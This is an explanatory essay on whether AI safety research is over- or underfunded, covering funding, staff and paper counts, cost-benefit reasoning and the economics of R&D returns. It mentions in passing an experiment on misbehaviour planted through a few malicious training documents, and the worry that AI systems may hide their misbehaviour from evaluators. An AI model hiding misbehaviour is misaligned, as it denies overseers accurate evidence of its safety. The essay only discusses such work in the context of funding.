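# Whether there is too much or too little AI safety research when no one agrees what it is worth

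## What the claim "too much" or "too little" says

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people intend. Capability research aims to make systems able to do more. Companies, charities and governments pay for safety research. People in the field often argue about whether they pay for the right amount, usually without saying what that amount would be.

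Many people who fund or study AI safety research think there is far too little of it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by staff of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls efforts to reduce risks from AI "profoundly underfunded" and estimates that climate philanthropy is about twenty times as large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper by economists on growth and extinction risk, calls the underinvestment "colossal". *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten), a 2025 forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist, calculates that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent in 2024.

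Critics ask what the money has produced. In the forum thread *The AI people have been right a lot*, one critic dismissed an experiment on detecting misbehaviour caused by a few malicious training documents. The critic wrote that it was like killing cancer cells in a petri dish, easy and not very informative. The essay *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* argues for spending some money, but much less than advocates want, and on different projects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most mental work.

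A third party to the dispute thinks both sides overlook the lack of an accepted measure of what safety research is worth. On this view, neither "too much" nor "too little" means anything without such a measure.

### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. To call an amount of research too large or too small is to compare it with a better amount.
2. Nobody can tell which of two amounts is better without an accepted measure of what the research is worth.
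3. AI safety research has no such measure.
4. Therefore nobody can say that there is too much or too little of it.

*Everything is neglected* takes a similar position. It is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct money to where it does the most good. The post argues that nearly every cause gets less than it "should", and that any cause can look underfunded or overfunded depending on what it is compared with. The same objection applies to the comparison with climate philanthropy, because a critic could pick a problem that attracts less money than AI safety and draw the opposite conclusion.

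Premise 3 is hard to deny. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who is trying to model how people make AI grants, used Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456* to ask informed readers to assign numerical weights to about 80 safety accomplishments. He also asked them to predict his own answers, so that he could separate real differences in worldview from noise in how people pick numbers. He would have no reason to run such a survey if the weights were already settled. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who has done the best-known calculation of how much to spend, at first found the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", as DT Next reported. He told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the exact right number.

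Premise 2 is the weak one. A buyer who is unsure whether a house is worth $300,000 or $500,000 still knows that $200,000 is a good price, and some judgements about research likewise hold under every valuation in a wide range. The conclusion also confuses what a claim means with whether anyone can prove it. A statement about the number of fish in a lake has a meaning before anyone counts them. No count will settle what research is worth, but that only means the speaker has to say which valuation they are assuming and in which sense the amount is wrong.

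### Four meanings of "too much"

A person who says that there is too much safety research may mean that the next project would do harm, and so would not be worth funding even if it were free. One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that a government spending $100 billion a year on AI risk could leave the world worse off than no spending at all. As evidence, the reader pointed to the many people in the field who accuse one another of having raised the risk. Some critics suspect that early safety advocates helped to start the race between AI companies. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful?* thought that a doubtful programme is often hard to stop later, because people who earn their living from it will resist its end.

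A milder complaint is that the next project does some good, but less than it costs. For example, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on car airbags and prevent about 5,000 deaths, at $1.2 million per death prevented, by the figures in Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* US agencies value a prevented death at around $10 million, so the benefit is roughly $50 billion. If the same airbags prevented only 500 deaths, each prevented death would cost $12 million, and in this sense the country would be buying too many airbags.

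Research can pass that test and still be the wrong purchase if the money would do more good elsewhere. Another commenter on the same forum post objected that charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million used in the case for AI safety. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* contains the right reply, which is that the two figures are in different units. The $10 million is what people would give up to avoid one expected death, while the $5,000 is what it costs a charity to prevent one. A fair comparison would set the $5,000 against the cost of preventing one expected death through safety research, which neither figure provides.

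The alternative use of money also affects how much credit someone can claim for moving it. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, an adviser persuades a donor to move $1 million from work that yields 95 units of value per dollar to work that yields 105. The new project yields 105 million units, but the adviser has added only 10 million, because the old one would have yielded 95 million.

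Finally, the total amount of safety research may be about right but badly distributed. Independent safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, while American philanthropy for AI safety is growing fast. A person who wants to move money from one line of research to another can consistently say there is too much of the first and too little of the second.

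"Too little" has the same range of meanings. In the weakest sense, it means only that more money could do some good, which is true of almost any field. Advocates often use the word "neglected", which adds to the confusion. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* notes that in everyday speech the word means "improperly ignored", so calling a field neglected already implies that it should get more. The post suggests "crowdedness" as a neutral word for the amount of resources a problem receives.

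### The condition for buying more

For any stated valuation, a short test decides whether the next unit of research is worth having:

**V × Δp > C**

V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe. Δp ("delta p") is how much lower the probability of the catastrophe is with the next unit of research than without it. C is the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resources. V and C must be in the same unit, usually money. More research is justified when Δp × V is greater than C.

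All four complaints can be expressed with this inequality. Harmful research has a negative Δp. Research that costs more than it is worth fails the inequality even when C is only the price paid, and research whose money would be better used elsewhere fails it when C is the full opportunity cost. In a bad mix, the inequality holds for some projects, but the money goes to others for which it fails.

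C can include much more than cash. An AI company that gives computing power to safety research must divert it from other uses, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models two possible sources. If the computing power comes from serving customers, they lose services now. If it comes from capability research, the finished system arrives later, and C should include the services lost in the delay.

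Δp depends on the research people do, and spending is a poor guide to that. If funders doubled every safety researcher's pay, spending would double but the amount of research might hardly change. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from their main partner, Good Ventures, in 2026, and described a shortage of people to find and develop the projects. With that shortage, spending can grow much faster than the amount of research.

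Even the spending totals are uncertain. Impatient_Longtermist put the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving's commitments for that year. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* puts American spending alone at $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Both posts still conclude that the field needs orders of magnitude more money.

### The first $100 million and the next

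The condition concerns the next unit of research, and the value of all the research so far can be a misleading guide to it. Suppose that the first $100 million cuts the risk of some catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and the next $100 million cuts it by a further 0.1 point. What each is worth depends on V:

| Value of avoiding the catastrophe | First $100 million is worth | Next $100 million is worth |
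|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |

In the middle row, the two purchases together cost $200 million and are worth $550 million, so a defender of the field can truthfully report $2.75 of benefit for every dollar, even though the second purchase returned only half of what it cost. The first purchase is worth its cost once V passes $10 billion, and the second once V passes $100 billion. Economists' money values for human extinction are far higher than the V in any row. At those values, the disagreement is about whether the next $100 million buys 0.1 of a point or thousands of times less.

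The "colossal" verdict in *The Economics of p(doom)* omits this step. In its model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. That figure measures the value of eliminating the risk. It would justify a large research budget if the research removed the risk, but it doesn't show how much risk the next dollar of research would remove.

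Low spending on a field does not show that it gets too little. The usual argument is that returns diminish, so the next dollar must achieve a lot in a field with little money. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that diminishing returns within each field do not guarantee this. The first dollar in one field may achieve less than the millionth in another. Returns can also rise for a while, for instance when a project is useless until it is complete.

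### Which term people disagree about

Two people may accept the inequality and quarrel over any of its three terms.

People disagree about V, the value of survival, and especially about whether people not yet born count. This disagreement may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gave future generations no weight and still found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified in most of his scenarios. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the far future.

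Jones adds, though, that how much to spend depends "on the effectiveness of such investment", which is Δp. The forum summary of his paper left this condition out, and a reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar would buy. There is little evidence on this. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* observes that capability researchers can often check whether a number went up, while some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. Critics who ask what the money has produced are also disputing Δp. The essay that argues for a smaller budget mostly disputes Δp too, because the beliefs it attributes to advocates, such as a better-than-even chance of AGI within a decade and a leading role for language models, are predictions about technology, and someone could reject all of them while valuing human survival exactly as highly as the advocates do.

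People who dispute C disagree about what the same money, researchers or computers would otherwise achieve. Only the dispute over V is about valuation itself, although estimating C may also require valuing the alternative use. The sceptical argument therefore applies to less of the disagreement than it seems to. Much of the rest is about facts that are hard to find out.

### Why companies may buy too little

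One argument for "too little", which needs no figure for V, is that safety research is partly a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as one that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. A published method for making AI systems safer is close to a public good, because any company can adopt it and the whole public gains if it prevents a disaster.

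In the middle row of the table, the first $100 million of research is worth $500 million to society as a whole. A company that would bear a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe would gain only $50 million from spending that $100 million, so it keeps its money. It may also hope that a rival will pay. Economists call this free riding, and if every company does it, nobody funds research worth five times its cost. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence, adds that companies have even less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

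Safety research is only partly a public good, because companies keep some of the benefit. Customers pay for products that behave well, and a company can keep its findings secret. Some safety work also makes a system more capable, which gives its developer a private reason to fund it and, as Blomquist and colleagues note, makes sharing the results more dangerous. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushed the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the model provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of its safety work.

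The case for a shortfall is stronger for exploratory research, whose costs come first and whose results spread to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes that case and treats public grants as essential. But the argument shows only that companies left to themselves would do too little. Donors and governments also pay for safety research, and a state with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to fund the work alone, whatever others contribute. How much of the gap they already fill depends on how much research there is and who pays for it.

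## Counting the money, people and papers

Researchers and journalists measure AI safety research in dollars, full-time workers, published papers or computing power. Each unit misses a different part of the field, and the totals can change severalfold depending on what counts as safety research.

### Dollars

Philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are the sums of the rows in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026. Its compiler used grant databases, announcements and job advertisements, and warned that many of the numbers were best guesses. The totals count some money twice because Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, also gives to organisations that make grants.

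The 2026 figure is a forecast, and parts of it are crude. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the compiler doubled the growth in a running total on its website over the first half of the year. The forecast also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

Some of this money pays for things other than research. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes liability laws and speed limits on AI development among his priorities. The bulletin also leaves out spending on research by governments and the companies' own safety teams.

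It is hard to tell from these totals how much funding grew. DT Next took its 2024 total of just over $100 million from a software engineer's analysis of grant databases. Its 2025 total is about five times as large, but the 2024 total was lower than Coefficient Giving's commitments alone, so part of the rise comes from a difference in method. The bulletin has figures from the same source in both years for Longview's giving, which more than doubled.

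### People

The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* puts the number of full-time AI safety workers in 2025 at about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. The compiler listed organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. A similar exercise in 2022 produced a total of 400.

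The list counts too few people at some organizations and too many at others. It has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the technical staff at about 18. It has 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

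The bigger gap is people who do safety work at places that do not call themselves safety organisations. The same wiki page cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including academics and staff at the major AI companies. China is probably another gap, since a list of full-time staff at dedicated organisations will miss most of the safety work there. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese government leads on safety, some companies sell it as a service, and for many people who worry about AI it is "more of a hobby".

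Estimates of safety staff at the AI companies vary widely. Parmy Olson's March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, uses figures from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 list had about 105 people at the first three companies and left out xAI. Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic alone, while the 2025 list had 40 there in technical research.

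Glass.ai searched broadly and included fellows on temporary contracts and people who collect bounties for reporting flaws. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said its numbers were too low, and declined to provide their own. If each of the 373 people cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the four companies would be spending nearly $190 million a year on safety staff, not counting computers. That is about a third of what the philanthropists gave in 2025.

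### Papers

About 2% of AI research was about safety, according to a study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that Semafor reported in 2024 in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The researchers searched a database of 260 million scholarly articles and counted those that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety, which they defined broadly to include more than existential risk. Of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, 5% were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. Worldwide, the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

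Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found a much larger share in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI they counted, 1,178, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The two studies cover different topics and institutions and define safety differently, so the gap between 2% and 12% does not show that safety research grew sixfold.

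Both studies miss unpublished work, such as tests for dangerous behaviour whose results a company keeps to itself. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in the Georgetown data, although it was already one of the best-known AI companies.

### Computing power

The companies have the best records of how they use computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect those records to be meticulous, since large training runs need months of planning. But in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training, the first stage of building a model. The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Outsiders can estimate computing use from what companies spend, but these estimates give little detail about what the computers were doing.

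Chan and colleagues propose that companies report computing power by activity, such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments and service to customers. Even a complete report would not show how much goes to safety, because safety work happens within several of those activities. Evaluation, for example, would include both tests for deception and tests of mathematical skill. The proposed software labels each job on a company's computers, but it would also need to label each job's purpose to give a safety total. Without that label, outsiders cannot check a promise like OpenAI's in 2023 to use 20% of its computing power on safety research.

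### What qualifies as safety research

A project can count as safety research because of its purpose or its effect. If safety research is work that people do to make AI less likely to cause serious harm, a project counts because of its purpose. Someone who counts by effect will include useful work by people who never thought about serious harm, and will leave out projects that aimed at safety but achieved nothing.

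Some university research on robustness counts as safety research when judged by its effect but may not when judged by its purpose. A robust system keeps working when its input is noisy or when someone tampers with it. A computer scientist may study robustness to make a product more reliable, and the result may also prevent a dangerous failure.

A similar problem arises when companies train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can reward answers that follow instructions and penalise dangerous ones, so the same training makes the product easier to sell and less useful to criminals. An accountant could assign the whole cost to safety, or only the part that the company would not have paid for anyway. Anthropic complained about the Glass.ai count, saying that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, which a search for safety job titles will not capture.

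Security work is also hard to count because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a system that finds flaws in software can help either a defender or an attacker. Glass.ai counted people who keep AI systems secure, and the 2025 list of organisations includes several security companies. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so some of its expected $250 million may go to work that others would not count.

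Headcounts depend heavily on whether they include governance research, which studies laws, company rules and international agreements. Counting only people in technical research would reduce the 2025 total by 44%. The full total includes 20 campaigners at Pause AI and 50 officials at the European AI Office, though research isn't the main job of either group.

Funding for one company could exceed everything else in the dollar total. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the reported funding of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, at $8 billion. The company's website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Counting the full $8 billion as safety funding would add more than four times the philanthropic total expected for 2026. But that sum is what investors have put in since 2024, not a year's spending,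 and the company intends to build the superintelligence as well as make it safe.

### How much academics contribute

The 2020 forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to estimate how much work the usual counts leave out. Its author started with 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and asked how much of their work helps with controlling AGI:

**relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

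C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capability, and S is the share that goes into making present systems safe. CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with AGI.

If, for illustration, C is 80%, S is 5% and both overlaps are 10%, the relevant share is 1.3%, or about 1,200 of 90,000 academics. The author discounted academic work by 80%, assuming that it helps much less than work aimed directly at AGI. That leaves the equivalent of about 230 dedicated researchers. The author knew of 37 full-time alignment researchers among the people who had posted on the Alignment Forum website since late 2018.

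SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. If SL is 1%, the estimate falls from 230 researchers to 23. The author acknowledged that the uncertainty was vast, and that academic work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be separate problems.

Commenters who work on alignment mostly thought the discount was too small. One thought the post's argument had about a 30% chance of being roughly right and guessed that dedicated researchers had produced about 70% of the work's value. The commenter thought that alignment needs people who are trying to solve it, and that research with other aims rarely helps with the core problems. The post had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and the commenter named two by dedicated safety researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. The post's author replied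 that the nine were just examples that had come to mind.

Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare gets plenty of attention because many academics study animals. Zoologists learn some things about animal minds that matter for welfare, but few people would count zoology departments as animal welfare organisations.

These replies are persuasive about AGI, which both sides had in mind, but less so about harm from present systems. A result that stops a medical system from failing is useful even if it never helps with AGI. And if dedicated researchers did 70% of the work by value, counting only them misses the other 30%.

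### Comparing safety progress with capability progress

Money, staff and computing power are inputs, and safety research could receive more of all three while falling further behind capability research. Chan and colleagues ask whether safety research is keeping pace now that AI systems do some of the work of AI research. They worry that AI may speed up capability research more, because progress on safety is harder to measure. For example, it is difficult to tell whether safety is improving when a system hides its misbehaviour.

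Five of their fourteen proposed measures bear on the pace of progress:

| Measure | What it would show | Could companies collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of AI systems on research tasks | Whether AI is improving faster at safety tasks or capability tasks | Yes, but there are too few safety tasks |
| Trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams | The same, with a human comparison | With much more effort, since experts are expensive to recruit |
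| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams gain as much speed from AI tools as other teams | Yes |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast capability is advancing | Mostly, though precise figures may require extra training runs |
| Headcount by team, and the spread of researchers' performance | How many people work on safety, and whether AI tools are widening the gaps between researchers | Headcount yes; performance is harder to standardise |

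The task scores and the surveys are the easiest to start with. Companies already publish many test results, and Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would have to write more tasks in areas such as red-teaming, where researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Surveys cost little to run, but people may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Outsiders could estimate headcounts from public profiles, as Glass.ai did.

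These measures would show whether AI tools help safety researchers as much as they help their colleagues, but not how much safer AI systems have become, since a team can work twice as fast on a method that fails.

### One dollar for safety to a hundred for capability

People often argue for more safety research by citing a ratio. *Safety Spending at Scale*, another wiki page, puts capability investment at 100 or 150 dollars for each dollar of safety spending, with the caveat that the ratio depends heavily on how safety is defined. Olson wrote in her column that the companies' investment in safety looked like "a rounding error".

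The size of the imbalance depends on what the person counting compares:

| Comparison | Safety's share |
|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide (*Safety Spending at Scale*) | About 1% |
| AI research papers, Georgetown data (Semafor) | 2% |
| Employees of four AI companies (Mint) | About 3% |
| Generative AI papers from eleven institutions (Strauss and colleagues) | 12% |

The ratios vary partly because of what the larger number in each one includes. The 11,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers, whom Chan and colleagues would exclude from a count of researchers. AI investment includes data centres that serve paying customers.

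But even a perfectly measured ratio of safety to capability spending would not show that there is too little safety research. A family with a $30 smoke alarm in a $300,000 house has spent $1 on the alarm for every $10,000 on the house. Whether it should buy a second alarm depends on the risk of fire and how much the second alarm would reduce the danger. Similarly, the spending ratio does not give the value of any term in V × Δp > C. The ratio would also go from 1:100 to 1:50 if companies halved their capability spending, even if they did no more safety research.

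Semafor mentions the opposite view, that 30,000 safety papers in five years is a lot for such a young technology. It might be, but this argument has the same weakness, because we can't tell from the number alone whether that is enough.

One way to complete the argument is to assume that safety spending must be a fixed proportion of capability spending. If every $20 of capability research creates risks that take $1 of safety research to remove, spending at 1:100 pays for only a fifth of what is needed. But the 1:20 ratio is hard to justify. Olson compares AI with aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, which built up their safety systems over decades, but she gives no spending ratios for them. The amount of safety research needed may also not grow in proportion to capability research, because a method that works on one model may work on the next hundred at little extra cost.

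A weaker premise is also enough. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on safety and $100 billion on capability. A 1% increase in safety spending costs $10 million, and a 1% increase in capability spending costs $1 billion. If the safety increase does more than a hundredth as much good as the capability increase, it is worth moving a dollar from capability to safety. That is a low threshold, but someone still has to show that extra safety research would meet it. If extra capability research does more harm than good, moving the dollar helps at any spending ratio, as long as extra safety research does some good.

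The premise can also be an estimate of the right amount. DT Next compared the $100 million spent in 2024 with the $300 billion a year, or 1% of GDP, that Jones's work suggests could be justified. Spending was 0.03% of that. The $1.8 billion that philanthropists expected to give in 2026 is 0.6%. If Jones's figure is right, there would be too little spending even if the true total were a hundred times the count. For someone who thinks the right amount is $2 billion a year, though, whether there is too little depends on the government, company and university work that the bulletin leaves out.

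## What economists can and cannot measure about research

Spending totals show what research costs, and governments also value most research at cost in the national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014) gives the American rules. Statisticians value research and development (R&D) at the market price when one organisation buys it from another, and at the cost of doing it when an organisation does it for its own use. The second rule covers most R&D because organisations do most of their R&D for themselves, as a paper for the UN Statistics Division points out.

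Statisticians have a good reason to measure in-house research by its cost. Nobody sells it, so it has no price, while payrolls and invoices are easy to check. But suppose two laboratories spend $10 million each, and one finds a treatment for a common disease while the other finds nothing. The accounts show $10 million of research at both. Because this method sets the value of research equal to its cost, whatever the researchers achieve, it can't show whether anyone spent too much or too little.

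Until 2013, American statisticians treated R&D as a running expense, like a factory's electricity bill. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) explains that they now treat it as an investment because it adds to a stock of knowledge that brings in income for years. The change raised measured GDP, but the accounts still value in-house research at the sum of its costs. So when an AI company studies the safety of its own models, the accounts record what it spent, which is part of C, but don't measure V × Δp.

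### Looking for research in the output figures

Economists who want the value of research instead of its cost look for its effects on production. They often treat knowledge as an input, alongside labour and machines:

**Q = A × X^β × K^γ**

Q is output, X is the ordinary inputs, K is the stock of knowledge from past R&D, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponent γ ("gamma") is roughly the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Suppose γ is 0.1 in an industry with $1 billion of output a year and $400 million of accumulated R&D. A 1% increase in K costs $4 million and adds about $1 million a year to output, so the return is 25% a year.

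Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, set out this method and two "very difficult problems" with it. The first is measuring K, the stock of knowledge. Economists usually add up past R&D spending and subtract an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date, so they still measure research by its cost. The second is measuring Q, output, which is hard in the industries that do the most research because their products keep changing.

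Health care is an extreme case because, as Griliches pointed out, research can make the sector's measured productivity fall. If a cheap vaccine wipes out a disease that used to fill hospital beds, hospitals treat fewer patients with much the same staff and buildings, so measured output per worker falls even though people are healthier.

A cruder method is to work out how much economic growth comes from additional labour and machines and to credit research with some of the rest. The rest is large. Griliches (1998) recalled in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that growth in ordinary inputs explains little of the growth in output. In 1962 the economist Edward Denison used this method to estimate that organised R&D returned about as much to society as investment in capital other than housing. If he was right, the government had no reason to encourage more R&D.

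Harry Johnson, an economist at the University of Chicago, called Denison's figures no more than "educated guesses" in a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' *Basic Research and National Goals* (1965). They left out most improvements in product quality, which much research aims at. They also compared growth with current R&D spending. If research takes many years to pay off, that growth came from earlier, much smaller budgets, and the return on those was higher.

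### Reasons to expect too little research, or too much

In two classic papers, Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that a market will produce too little research, mainly because a company can't keep all the benefit of what it discovers. Suppose a new process costs $10 million to discover and is worth $4 million to the company that discovers it and $3 million to each of five others. The process is worth $19 million in total, but no company will pay $10 million to make $4 million. The $15 million that goes to the others is called a spillover.

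Research is also riskier for a company than for society, because a result may turn out to be useless to the company that paid for it and useful to someone else. The company can protect its return by keeping the result secret, but then society benefits less from it. Johnson thought all of this applied most strongly to basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake. Economists still give much the same reasons for public funding, as in the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998).

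Nelson also had an ingenious argument for more public funding that needs no estimate of what research is worth. Companies do some basic research, and a profit-seeking company will add projects until the last one only just pays for itself. Because of spillovers, that last project is worth more to society than to the company, and therefore more than it costs. If universities can do equally useful work at the same cost, the country should pay for more of it. Johnson replied that, on this logic, the government should keep adding money until no company had any reason to do basic research. Nelson admitted that his assumption about universities and companies was shaky.

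Other effects can lead to too much research. If several laboratories pursue the same idea, every success after the first adds little. A drug company may spend an extra $50 million to file a patent a month before its rival. It wins the whole patent, but patients get the drug only a month earlier. A new product can also earn most of its money by taking customers from an old one. If a drug brings in $100 million a year, of which $90 million used to go to a slightly worse drug, the company's gain is far larger than society's. In cases like these, Nelson's last project may be worth less to society than it costs.

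Theory alone can't tell us which of these effects is stronger.

### The best amount against the actual amount

Charles Jones, who later calculated how much to spend on AI risk, and John Williams tried to find the balance from data in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998). They started from published estimates of the social return to R&D, which ranged from 30% to over 100% a year according to the 1997 version of the paper. Using a model of economic growth, they concluded that these estimates were a lower bound on the true return, and that the best amount of R&D was at least two to four times the actual amount.

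A simplified calculation shows how a rate of return can be used to estimate the right amount of research spending. Suppose that research returns 30% a year and other investments return 7%. Society gains by moving money into research until its return has also fallen to 7%. If the return halves each time spending doubles, spending should rise to 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3 times its present level. If other investments return 14% instead, spending should rise to about 2.1 times its present level. The answer is also about 2.1 times if other investments return 7% but each doubling of research spending cuts its return to a quarter. The right amount therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish as well as on the current return.

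This method estimates the size of the shortfall but does not explain it, and any errors in the published estimates carry over into the result. In later work, the same two economists built a model with four effects: companies cannot charge for the full benefit to their customers, new ideas help later researchers, laboratories duplicate one another's work, and new products displace old ones. With realistic values, the model economy usually did too little research. It did too much only when duplication and interest rates were both high. High interest rates matter because the benefits of research arrive late.

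### What research does for neighbours and to rivals

A company's research can help other companies or take business from them, and a study that measures only its total effect on them mixes the two. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by measuring how close companies are in technology and in the product market. Two companies are close in technology if they patent in similar fields, and close in the product market if they sell similar things. A maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines may use much of the same technology without competing for customers.

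If knowledge spills over, a company should do better when companies with similar technology do more R&D. Its shares should lose value when its competitors do more, if research takes business from rivals. The 2007 version of the paper tested both predictions on American companies from 1980 to 2001. It found both effects, and the knowledge spillovers outweighed the losses to rivals.

A correlation alone would not show this, because a breakthrough in chip design might lead every chip company to do more research and also make them all more valuable, even if none learned anything from the others. The economists therefore looked at changes in federal and state tax breaks for R&D, which alter how much research companies do for reasons that have little to do with scientific opportunity.

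They found that the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. If a company earns 10% on its last project, society earns at least 20%. The social return was lower for small companies, which tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use what they learn.

In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from 3 to 4. This is good evidence that American companies do too little ordinary R&D. Unlike many figures about research, the ratio is about returns on the next dollar spent.

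### The return to all innovation

The broadest estimate is by Jones and Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). This Jones is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, and his co-author is Lawrence Summers of Harvard. Their approach is to compare everything a country spends on innovation with all the growth that innovation brings. If a country stopped innovating for a year, it would save that year's spending, but its income would be lower in every later year. In its simplest form:

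**benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ s**

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person from innovation, r is the discount rate used to compare future income with present income, and s is the share of national income spent on innovation. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and spending of 2.7%, which are roughly American values, a year of innovation is worth 36% of a year's income and costs 2.7%. That is about $13 of benefit for every dollar spent.

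The result is lower if innovation takes time to spread or if some growth has other causes:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| All growth comes from innovation, with no delay | $13.30 |
| Benefits start ten years later | $8.20 |
| Only half of growth comes from innovation | $6.70 |
| Both of these changes | $4.10 |

Jones and Summers considered delays too, along with investment in machines, learning on the job, health benefits, errors in productivity statistics and spillovers between countries. They found that, even on conservative assumptions, the benefits were many times the costs.

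An advantage of Jones and Summers's approach is that it includes the cost of every failed and duplicated project. In 1958, Griliches published a still-famous estimate that research on hybrid corn was earning at least 700% a year by 1955. Johnson (1975), in *Economic Problems of Science Policy*, noted that economists tended to study successful research, and that Griliches himself had warned against assuming that any amount of research would pay.

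But $13 for each dollar is an average return, and the average could be that high even if the last dollar spent returned less than a dollar. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against stopping research but a weaker one for doing more.

### Choosing between sciences without a common unit

All of these estimates measure the benefits of research in money. In the 1960s, scientists and economists argued about how to divide public funds between fields whose benefits nobody could measure that way.

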